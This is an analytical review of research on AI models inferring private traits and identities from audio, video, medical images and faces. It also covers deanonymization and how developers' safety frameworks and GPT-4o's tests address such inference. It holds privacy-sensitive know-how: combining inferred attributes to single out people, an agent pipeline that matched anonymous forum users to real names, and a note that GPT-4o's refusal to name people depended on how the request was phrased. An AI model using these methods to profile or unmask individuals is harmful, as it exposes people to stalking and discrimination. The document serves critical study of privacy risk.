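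A positive result that raises a person's probability of illness only from 1% to 8% can still matter, because an insurer might find it profitable to charge everyone with that result more, though most of them are well. Doctors handle weak positives by following up with a better test. *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* describes an audio language model that puts vocal signs of illness in home-care recordings into plain language, and in that setting a clinician can examine the patient. If a voice assistant infers illness without telling the user, the user can't have the result checked.

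### Profiles built from sound clips

*The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for inferences from sound. The study began with recordings of patients who had one of six diseases. Random answers would name the right disease 10.9% of the time. Without special training, the audio model Qwen2-Audio was right 48.8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26.5% and an older Qwen model 4.3%.

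This is better evidence than HearSay's that general models can sometimes detect illness in speech, but the test probably favors conditions that are easy to hear. The collections include people with movement disorders, who often speak slowly or indistinctly. The researchers did not report a transcript control for this test, so the models may also have used what the speakers said.

Some models did worse when asked to explain their answers. Qwen2-Audio's score for inferring diseases fell from 48.8% to 33.5%. In one case, it correctly identified a Scottish accent but changed its answer to American when it had to give reasons.

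The main test required people with known attributes, such as income, habits and personality. Few volunteers would share all these details, so the researchers created 80 artificial people. Experts searched public sound libraries for clips that seemed to indicate particular attribute values, and the researchers assigned these clips at random to speakers from a speech collection, using voice conversion to keep each person's voice consistent. A second set contains 40 characters from six American television dramas that premiered after September 2024, too late for most of the models to have learned about them in training.

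The assembled profiles don't describe real people, so there is no true income for a model to get right. A high score means the model agreed with the experts about what a high income sounds like. The television dataset has a similar problem, since writers and actors decide how a rich character talks.

In the researchers' system, Gifts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used only for text and writes instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro on what to detect in the audio. Gemini generates an answer, and Claude then writes short questions about supporting clues, which Gemini answers with "true", "false" or "uncertain". If the clues don't support the answer, Gemini must generate another. Finally, Claude combines the results from all of a person's clips.

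Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100 across 12 attributes of the artificial people, compared with 76.9 for Gemini alone. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so these are not percentages of correct answers. On income, Claude scored 83.5 using only transcripts and written descriptions of the sounds, compared with 87.5 for Gifts, so most of the income score was available without hearing the voice.

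Fifty people also judged three of the profiles, using search engines and chatbots. They averaged 67.3 points in 34.7 minutes, while Gifts averaged 89.8 points in 8.2 minutes. The difference in speed is convincing, but the difference in accuracy is less so because it rests on three artificial profiles. Some of the largest gaps were also in habits and social preferences, where another Claude model graded how closely each answer matched the experts' label. People and Gifts both scored 100 on gender, and people came within four points of Gifts on social stratum.

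### Training a general model for the trait

The results so far mostly concern general models as their developers released them. In *AudioPrivacy*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy improves when someone trains a model to infer personal attributes. They collected 227 hours of audio from 1,000 Chinese speakers, who used their own phones to record themselves talking, singing, coughing, clapping and climbing stairs. The speakers reported 11 attributes, including age, education and shoe size.

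The score compares a model's error with that of a baseline that hears nothing:

100 × (1 − model's error / baseline's error),

with negative values set to zero. For categories such as gender, the error is one minus the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight. For quantities such as height, it is the average distance from the true value. A score of 0 means that the audio gave the model no advantage over the baseline, and 100 means that it made no errors.

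The table shows scores from ordinary speech. The specialized figure is the score of the better of two networks trained separately for each attribute. The other columns are for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open-weight model.

| Attribute | Specialized network | General model as released | General model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93.3 | 86.2 | 94.9 |
| Height | 40.9 | 32.0 | 53.5 |
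| Age | 32.0 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Region | 29.4 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Education | 8.5 | 0 | 28.4 |

Even the released model's height score may mostly reflect guessing. The baseline for height is the middle of the range in the data, and a model can beat it without using the audio by guessing a typical height for Chinese adults. Another model, MiMo-Audio, scored 28.7 on height from speech and 30.0 from footsteps and other non-vocal sounds, but zero on gender from both. It probably gave nearly the same height every time.

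Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, greatly improved the predictions. He and colleagues used 800 of the speakers and went through the data only three times. The resulting model predicted all 11 attributes at once and beat the specialized networks on more than half of them. A low score for an open-weight model is therefore only weak reassurance, because anyone with suitable recordings can fine-tune it.

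The study did not hold sex constant, so some of the accuracy on height, weight and shoe size must come from detecting the speaker's sex. The accuracy on education is harder to explain by sex, but education may be related to age or regional accent.

### Everyday videos compared with human judgment

Videos can show a person's clothes, rooms, possessions and behavior as well as record their voice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked models and 60 other people to infer seven facts about whoever made each video, and allowed both to answer "unknown". The human judges almost never gave that answer, except about location, while many of the models gave it most of the time.

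The table shows accuracy on the questions that each model answered, with its percentage of "unknown" answers in brackets.

| Attribute | People | Qwen-VL-Plus, whole video | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1 | 74.5 (18.3) | 78.1 (43.4) |
| Age group | 55.7 | 38.9 (4.0) | 72.8 (34.2) |
| Education | 38.0 | 40.6 (5.2) | 51.2 (64.7) |
| Income | 22.8 | 26.3 (4.8) | 58.1 (71.0) |
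| Occupation | 29.9 | 34.8 (8.3) | 68.3 (56.8) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the models' ability as superhuman, but the comparison is uneven because the models could skip hard videos by answering "unknown". If those answers count as wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right occupation for 29.5% of the videos, almost exactly the same as people, and the right income for 16.8%, below the human figure. Qwen-VL-Plus answered nearly everything and did about as well as people on education, income and occupation, but much worse on age. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o-mini was 76.9% accurate on occupation in one setting, but it answered for only 3.5% of the videos, or about 18.

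A fair test would score people on the same videos for which each model gave an answer. Still, a model that answers only when it is likely to be right is useful to someone looking for a few wealthy targets among thousands of strangers, because they don't need an answer for most of them.

Some of the reasoning was little more than stereotype. A model inferred that one videographer was a woman because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water, which it treated as typical of female creators. It also inferred that the videographer was single because nobody else appeared. Both answers could be right, but the same reasoning would label a married person who films alone as single.

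The researchers also obscured objects that the models had cited as evidence and repeated the questions. For gender, the cited objects were generally the ones that affected the answer. For other attributes, the cited objects were a weak guide to what affected the answer, and common objects such as phones could lower accuracy even when a model had named them as important. Covering up the objects a model mentions is therefore an unreliable way to protect a video.

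Models can also report visible traits that aren't there. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models whether photographs showed attributes such as a person's gender or hair color. The researchers checked 50 pictures in which all three models reported a visible gender and the original human labeler had not. The models were right in 18% of them, and their mistakes included reporting a gender for statues, drawings and dolls.

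### Medical images and sleep recordings

Medical images can contain information about a patient that doctors were not looking for. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on pictures of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and smoking with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

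A similar study, *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), includes a baseline that predicts age without access to the image. The baseline was off by 7.2 years on average, and the best network by 2.8. The AUC for smoking was at most 0.69, so smoking seems much harder to infer than age or sex.

Race was a greater surprise, because doctors can't see it in an X-ray. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The 2022 journal version, with Judy Gichoya as first author, reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays from outside the training data. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and from the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither explains the result. Some of the signal may come from how staff take the picture. *The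 Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute heavily.

A patient's type of health insurance is not a physical trait, but in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), a network inferred it from X-rays with an AUC of 0.70. The network focused on joints and the edges of bones, and the researchers suspected that it was estimating age. This is plausible in the United States, where most people become eligible for public insurance at 65.

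Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tested that explanation. They used only X-rays without signs of disease and got AUCs of about 0.67 and 0.68 on two collections. The signal remained when they controlled for age, race and sex. They suggest that the networks detect traces of equipment, clinical surroundings or the care a patient has received. An AUC of 0.67 is too low to judge one patient's finances, but a diagnostic model could pick up the same signal and treat richer and poorer patients differently.

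The networks in these studies all learned from labels for the trait. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examined three image encoders not built to infer demographics, and trained only a simple classifier on the vectors they produced. The table gives the resulting AUCs for chest X-rays from one collection.

| Encoder | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
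| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 is a general encoder trained on ordinary pictures, and RAD-DINO is a version of it adapted to X-rays. Both learned without demographic labels to produce vectors that separate men from women almost perfectly, so the models retain this information. But a person still had to train a classifier on labeled examples to extract it, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot with such an encoder would state a patient's race if asked.

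It also leaves open whether a diagnostic model uses the information. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) distinguishes two ways it might. A model could use age as a shortcut, classifying an old patient as ill because most of the ill patients in its training data were old. Or the disease and ageing could change the same tissue, so that a good detector of one inevitably responds to the other. Removing all information about age would fix the first problem but make the diagnosis less accurate in the second case.

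Some developers seek this extra information deliberately. ICT&Health's *AI reads biological ageing from routine chest X-rays* (2025) describes a model that estimates how fast a person's body is ageing, often more accurately than DNA-based tests.

Sleep recordings can help predict many diseases at once. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained SleepFM on 585,000 hours of brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals from about 65,000 people. It predicted 130 conditions from a single night's recording with a C-index of at least 0.75. The C-index is the chance that, of two patients, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who develops the condition sooner. For dementia, it was 0.85. Age alone predicts dementia fairly well, but SleepFM generally beat a model that had only demographic data.

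These were laboratory recordings with many sensors, but watches collect simpler data from far more people. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 2.5 billion hours of wearable data from 162,000 people and tested on 57 health-related tasks. As with the X-ray encoders, the general training did not target these tasks, and the researchers then used labeled examples to make the predictions. People who buy a watch to count steps may not expect the same data to support a medical profile.

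### Sexual orientation and politics from faces

The most disputed inferences concern traits that have no obvious physical sign. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, used 35,326 photographs from a dating site. A face-recognition network turned each photograph into a vector, and a simple classifier learned to predict sexual orientation from the vectors. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a heterosexual person, the system correctly identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. With five photographs of each person, the system's accuracy rose to 91% and 83%.

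Each such pair contains one gay and one heterosexual person by design, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Wang and Kosinski also drew a sample of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Even with five photographs of each man, 53 of the 100 men the system ranked most likely to be gay were heterosexual.

Wang and Kosinski argued that both grooming and face shape contributed. They linked face shape to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Critics compared this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features.

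In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell proposed a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed on average in makeup, glasses and facial hair. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions about such habits identified the lesbian in a pair of women about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the network did from a photograph. They also argued that camera angle changes the apparent shape of a face. A selfie taken from below makes a man's jaw look larger, so a network's predictions could reflect camera angle rather than anatomy.

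John Leuner (2019) tested some of these objections in *A Replication Study*, using 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. His network was right for 68% of men and 77% of women. Its predictions held up when he changed a person's makeup, glasses, facial hair or head angle, which suggests that no single one of these fully explains its accuracy. But a model given only extremely blurred faces still reached 63% and 72%. Such pictures contain little besides color, brightness and rough outlines, so much of the signal does not require fine facial anatomy. Leuner left open how much came from the face itself and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

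The debate over inferring political orientation from faces followed a similar course, with better controls. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. The system correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when both people shared the same age, gender and ethnicity. Human accuracy was 55%. People had still chosen the photographs themselves, with their own hairstyles, expressions and backgrounds.

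To control for self-presentation, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions, the same clothing, and no makeup or jewelry. Predictions from these pictures correlated with political views at 0.22 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21. Some signal therefore remains under strict controls, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in political views, far too little to identify one person's politics. The signal may also include the effects of habits that change the face, such as diet or time in the sun.

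The grooming explanation matters much more for claims about biology than for the person in the photograph, because a government that searches dating profiles for gay men can identify them by a haircut as easily as by a jawline. The cause still affects the extent of the danger. A classifier that depends on flattering selfies should do worse on passport photographs, and people can change their grooming if they know it reveals their sexual orientation. All these systems learned from thousands of labeled faces, so their accuracy is not evidence that a general chatbot could make the same inferences when asked.

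## Inferring who someone is

An estimate of someone's age or income can do more harm once it is tied to a particular person. A model can do this by matching a face or voice to a known person, as when it names the politician in a photograph. It can also single out a stranger by combining attributes until only one person fits. And it can link several items to one individual, for example by inferring that the woman in a vacation snapshot is the patient on a medical form, even without identifying her by name.

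### Counting down to one person

A fact that is true of a share p of all people supplies log₂(1/p) bits of information, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of the world's about 8.2 billion people takes about 33 bits. A model could narrow the candidates by placing a photograph in a neighborhood of 5,000 people and estimating the sex and age of the resident it shows.

| Fact | Share of people it fits | Bits | People left |
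|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood | 1 in 1.64 million | 20.6 | 5,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 2,500 |
| Ten-year age band | 1 in 8 | 3.0 | about 300 |

Together these facts supply 24.6 bits. The remaining 8.3 bits could come from one unusual detail, such as a job that only one resident in 300 has. Location supplies most of the information, so a model that finds the neighborhood but not the house has still greatly narrowed down who the person could be.

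An attacker who knows that only one person fits a set of attributes still has to find that person's name. This requires either a source that lists names next to those attributes, such as a company's staff page, or going to the neighborhood and looking.

The bits add up this way only if the attributes are independent, so that the neighborhood has the same mix of ages and sexes as the world. In general,

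log₂ 1/P(A, B) = log₂ 1/P(A) + log₂ 1/P(B | A),

which means that a second fact counts only for what it adds among people who already fit the first. If half the residents are students in their twenties, learning that someone is in their twenties supplies one bit instead of three and leaves 1,250 people. If only one resident in a hundred is that young, the same fact supplies 6.6 bits and leaves 25. People who are unusual for where they live are therefore easier to single out.

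The calculation also assumes that every attribute is right. If the man in the photograph is 41 and the model puts him in his thirties, he is not among the 300 remaining candidates. Further facts can only narrow the list towards somebody else, and the result looks the same as a correct identification. If the model infers five attributes, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the right person stays on the list in only 59% of cases. Most estimates of age, income or education from a voice are much less accurate than 90%.

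A careful attacker would move poorly fitting candidates down the list instead of removing them. This keeps the right person on the list, but each attribute supplies less information. For example, if eight age bands are equally common and an age estimate is right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other bands, the estimate provides an average of 2.25 bits instead of 3.

### Profiles inferred from a voice

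In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) measured how well imperfect inferences about attributes single people out. They took YouTube recordings of 72 celebrities and labeled each person's gender, age group (one of three), accent (one of 29, based on nationality) and profession (one of six). They then inferred the same attributes with classifiers trained on other people's voices. With many recordings per person, the classifiers were right 99% of the time for gender, 83% for age, 75% for accent and 60% for profession.

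The table shows the percentage of speakers in groups of each size, where a group consists of everyone with the same four attributes.

| Size of the speaker's group | True attributes | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody else has the profile) | 38.9 | 31.9 |
| Fewer than 5 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Fewer than 10 | 72.2 | 80.6 |

Inference errors slightly reduced the number of people with unique profiles, but they also broke up the large groups whose members had been protected by sharing the same profile. Rahman and colleagues conclude that inference errors do not reliably protect privacy. This holds when privacy is measured by uniqueness, but a unique profile that is wrong points to the wrong person or to nobody. If the errors were independent, all four attributes would be right for only about 37% of the speakers.

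The researchers therefore simulated an attack. The attacker infers a profile from one recording of an unknown speaker and looks for the same profile among the 72 known people, choosing at random if several match. This identified 28% of speakers when the attacker knew everyone's true attributes, and 33% when the attacker had instead inferred the known people's attributes from other recordings. Random choice would identify 1.4%. Inferred attributes worked better because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misclassifies a Canadian as American in both recordings, the two profiles still match.

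These success rates may be too high. When the researchers disguised the unknown speaker's voice with anonymization software, the classifier got the profession right only 26% of the time. An exact match with the person's true profile requires the right profession, so it could succeed at most 26% of the time, but the published error rate implies a success rate of 38%. The calculation may leave out speakers whose profile matched nobody, which would inflate the other rates too.

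The group was also very small, with only 72 people. Singling out one of them takes 6.2 bits of information, while the four attributes have 1,044 possible combinations, which provide at most 10 bits on average. In a city of a million, nearly a thousand people would share an average profile. A voice profile of this kind can identify a speaker within a company department or a list of suspects, but searching a larger population requires something more specific, such as a location.

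### Risks that arise only in combination

Software that checks pictures for private content usually looks for single items, such as faces or license plates. Tsaprazlis and colleagues give the example of a picture showing a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a few people.

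The framework sorts attributes into four levels. Level 1 contains unique identifiers, such as a recognizable face or a passport number. Level 2 contains facts that are sensitive or that can identify a person with a little outside information, such as a full name or a diagnosis. Level 3 contains facts that identify someone only in combination, such as age, occupation and clues to location. Level 4 contains mostly harmless context, such as furniture. A formula turns the number of attributes at each level into a score from 0 to 1.

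The formula accounts for combinations of attributes less well than the idea behind it does. One attribute from a higher level always outweighs any number from lower levels, so postal code, birth date and gender, which together single out most Americans, score below a full name that thousands of people may share. The formula also treats all attributes within a level as equally revealing, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

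They used the framework to test whether models detect such risks in 6,736 images. When asked only for a score, Google's Gemini 3 Flash put 40% of the images at the right level and underestimated the risk by 0.17 on average. When the prompt explained the four levels, the model got 70% right and no longer underestimated the risk on average. Some of this agreement may arise because Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two models that produced the labels.

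In another test, the researchers told Gemini to assume that the faces in 100 high-risk images were perfectly anonymized. It still gave high risk scores to pictures with government documents, but often scored medical settings near zero. Someone who asks a model whether a photo is safe to post could therefore be falsely reassured about a kind of risk that people also find hard to notice.

Removing the clues helps somewhat. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) describes a system that asks a model what it can infer from a photo and why, finds the objects responsible, paints over those the user selects, and repeats the check. On 500 images, this lowered the average risk score from 0.314 to 0.161. The system isn't designed to stop attackers who already have private information about the person. A former partner, for example, may need only one more clue.

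An experiment in *Contrastive Privacy* (Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine, 2026) shows how much such knowledge matters. The researchers edited pictures of an invented person to hide the person's identity, and an image-comparison model found no remaining link to that person. After they trained the same model further on the person, it did find a link, and they had to remove the clothing as well to eliminate it.

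### Linking pictures and documents

The largest test of linking is *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with nine tasks in English and Chinese. It covers 36 kinds of attributes, including faces, medical records, bank details and travel. Four tasks test perception, such as finding a license plate or copying an account number. The other five test what the researchers call privacy reasoning, such as deciding whether two images concern the same person, or going from a face to a location and then to a name.

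For the reasoning tasks, Sun and colleagues invented 40 people, each with ten images and a written description, so models could not already know who they were. But the material contains explicit identifiers, such as names and faces, that connect the items. The test therefore mostly measures how well models combine facts that someone has already disclosed in different places, and to a lesser extent how well they infer hidden ones.

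The researchers tested more than 50 models. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for four of them. Refusals count as failures in every column except the fourth.

| Model | Perception | Reasoning | Reasoning, answered questions only | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

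Sun and colleagues conclude that the risk to individuals comes more from models' reasoning than from their perception. The higher reasoning scores only weakly support this, because the two kinds of tasks are scored on different scales. Perception tasks require models to copy text exactly and draw boxes accurately, while a question about whether two pictures show the same person has only two possible answers.

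Changing the prompt gives better evidence of whether explicit reasoning helps. When the researchers told models to identify the relevant attributes, connect the evidence and then answer, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.93 for Qwen3-VL, from 0.85 to 0.91 for Llama 4 and from 0.52 to 0.57 for GPT-5. So explicit reasoning helps, but the models achieved most of their accuracy without it. Model size made little difference. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reasoning model scored 0.871 and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 0.874, so someone who wants to profile people doesn't need a large model or a company's permission.

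GPT-5's low overall score comes largely from refusals. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time, though the questions it answered may have been easier than those it refused. It refused more often when set to reason for longer (68% of the time at high effort, compared with 30% at low effort). At high effort its score fell to 0.10, which refusals alone don't explain, since 91% accuracy on the 32% of questions it answered would have given a score of about 0.29.

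### Naming a face

General models can name many celebrities from their faces. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice forged historical photographs. It uses only named people whom Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, could identify from a portrait without any surrounding scene.

However, a model can name a person correctly without using the face. Bao and colleagues replaced a public figure's face with an artificial one in each of 132 famous photographs and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Kimi-K3 still gave the original person's name in 62% of its responses, and the highest rate among the models was 73%. Kimi-K3 could often tell that the new face was wrong when shown only that face. It had recognized the photograph and took the name from its memory of the scene.

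*NAMESAKES* (2026) tested image generators, which go from a name to a face rather than from a face to a name. It covers 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, from stars to obscure figures, and uses page views to estimate their fame. The more famous a person was, the more likely a generator was to have memorized their face. Fame is a matter of degree, and one model may recognize someone like Pan Tianhong when another does not.

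A model with no memory of a person can only compare one picture with another. In *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models had to find a given face among four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. All the faces belonged to East Asian men, which prevented the models from relying on gender or ethnicity. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right 84% of the time for celebrities it knew and 66% for artificial faces it had never seen. The 2-billion-parameter version was right 77% and 41% of the time, respectively.

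Shahgir and colleagues think the models name each face and then match the names, which works only for people the models can name. The pictures may also explain part of the gap. The researchers used an image generator to make new views of each person, and it may have drawn celebrities more consistently because it had also learned their faces.

Dedicated face recognition software is much better than general multimodal models at telling whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested open-weight models on this task, using pairs of photographs of which half matched. The best general model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated system. On photographs taken many years apart, the scores were 66% and 98%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy also varied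 more between groups, from 77% for white faces to 60% for African faces, while the dedicated system scored at least 97% for every group. These models are now old, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

A model that compares pairs of faces well can still be too inaccurate to search a large collection. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports that one of 41 models accepted 96.8% of pairs showing the same person in a standard set of photographs, while wrongly accepting 1% of pairs showing different people. At that rate, each search of a database of a million faces would produce about 10,000 wrong candidates. The same model would be quite useful to someone who already has a suspect in mind and wants to check one photograph.

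Many commercial models decline to name people in pictures. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) reports that a 2024 version of GPT-4o usually replied that it could not identify individuals when asked for a name. The researchers could still use it to check whether particular well-known politicians appeared in Instagram pictures, so the refusal depended on the form of the request. It is also hard to tell from a refusal whether a model could identify a private person, since it may decline to name people it cannot recognize.

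### Comparing voices

Voices are harder for general models to recognize than faces. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of celebrity recordings and asked how likely each pair was to come from the same speaker. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts pairs from different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects pairs from the same speaker. Random guessing gives 50%.

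| System | Standard pairs | Pairs with speakers of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 22.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 audio model, 7 billion parameters | 37.0 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| Dedicated speaker recognition | 0.9 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o-audio did much worse when both speakers in a pair had the same gender, so gender probably explains much of its success on the standard pairs. It had also identified the speaker's gender correctly in 97% of cases. How the researchers asked the question may have lowered the scores, because the models used at most 16 different confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from.

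*SpeakerSleuth* (2026) tested whether twelve audio models could tell if all the turns attributed to one speaker in a dialogue came from the same person. When the models also had the other speakers' words as text, they often missed even a change from a male to a female voice. They did better at comparing and ranking different versions of a recording, which suggests that they detect more in the audio than they use when checking a dialogue.

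Neither study tested whether models can name a speaker. But a model that can barely tell whether two recordings are of the same person is unlikely to recognize a private person from a voice message.

Anyone willing to do some training could change this quickly. Thebaud and colleagues connected a dedicated speaker recognition network to a language model with only 1.1 billion parameters, then trained the connection and a small set of added weights. The combined system had an error rate of 1.9% on the standard pairs.

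### How inferred traits feed a search

AI models can sometimes identify anonymous writers from the traits their posts reveal. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarize each user's posts, including facts the user stated and others the model inferred. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent searched the web for a matching person. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

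People who link their accounts to their real names probably take less care to hide than most anonymous users, as Lermen and colleagues point out, so the 67% is likely too high for other accounts. The experiment also doesn't show how much the inferred facts contributed beyond the stated ones.

A second system from the same study suggests how such a search can succeed even when an attribute is wrong. It turns each profile into a vector, finds the most similar profiles in a database, and has a reasoning model compare the best candidates in detail. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 4.4% of the users by similarity alone and 45.1% with the reasoning step. Neither step requires an exact match on every attribute, so a candidate five years older than the estimate can still rank first if the employer, hobbies and home town fit.

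The study used only text, but a neighborhood inferred from a photograph or an accent inferred from a recording could go into the same profile. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) calls the general process "inference-driven linkage", the reconstruction of an identity from scattered clues that would not identify anyone on their own. According to a summary in *AgentDoxx* (2026), this can happen during seemingly harmless analysis tasks, even when nobody asks the agent to identify anyone.

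## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations catch these inferences

OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations, which help it decide whether to release a model, do not test for inferences about people. The company's other safety tests cover some of these inferences, but mostly by checking whether a model declines to answer.

### What the frameworks track

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds "research categories", such as long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards, which could pose severe risks but don't yet qualify for tracking. Neither list includes inference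 about people.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The same three categories still appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026).

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, the same four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code also asks developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, so a developer could add large-scale inference about people to its list, but OpenAI has not.

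Neither Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 nor Anthropic's policy of May 2025 named inference about people. Google DeepMind's framework set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and also addressed misaligned models. Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research.

OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Inferring a home address from a snapshot meets most of these criteria. Researchers have measured it, and the harm is irreversible because a stalker who learns an address cannot be made to forget it. It is less clearly novel, since skilled people could already do it, though more slowly.

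The main obstacle is severity. The severe harms in OpenAI's second framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A stalker who finds one victim causes far less harm than that, and a thousand stalkers who use the same model cause a thousand separate incidents. If exposure cost each victim $2,000 on average (an invented figure), a single incident would have to expose more than half a million people to exceed the $1 billion threshold. Someone could do that by running a model over a huge collection of scraped photographs, but most of the harm would probably come from many small cases.

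A developer can address a risk without tracking it in its dangerous-capability framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and handles it through rules for the model's behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It could treat inference about people similarly, so readers would need to check the rest of the system card for such measures.

### The voice tests of 2024

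OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported several tests of this kind. GPT-4o processes speech directly, so it has access to the speaker's voice as well as the words. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers tested it in 45 languages, trying to provoke harmful behavior that included identifying people, working out locations and attributing sensitive traits. OpenAI turned some of their findings into scored tests.

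In the speaker identification test, OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify a speaker from voice alone. OpenAI allowed it to identify a speaker from the content of the recording and to name the source of a famous quotation. For example, if a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o was supposed to answer Abraham Lincoln.

Another test covered inferences about a speaker's traits. OpenAI defined an "ungrounded inference" as one about something that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as the speaker's race, occupation, religious beliefs, intelligence or sexual preference. GPT-4o had to refuse questions that called for such inferences. "Sensitive trait attribution" covered traits that a voice could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, and here OpenAI wanted a hedged answer, for instance that the speaker sounds British.

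The table shows how often an early version and the released version behaved as OpenAI wanted.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when identification is allowed | 70% | 83% |
| Refuses ungrounded inferences and hedges on sensitive traits | 60% | 84% |

The last row combines two opposite behaviors, refusing and hedging. If half the questions were of each type, a model could score 84% by hedging whenever it should and refusing only 68% of the questions it should refuse, or the other way round. The score therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4o speculated about a speaker's religion.

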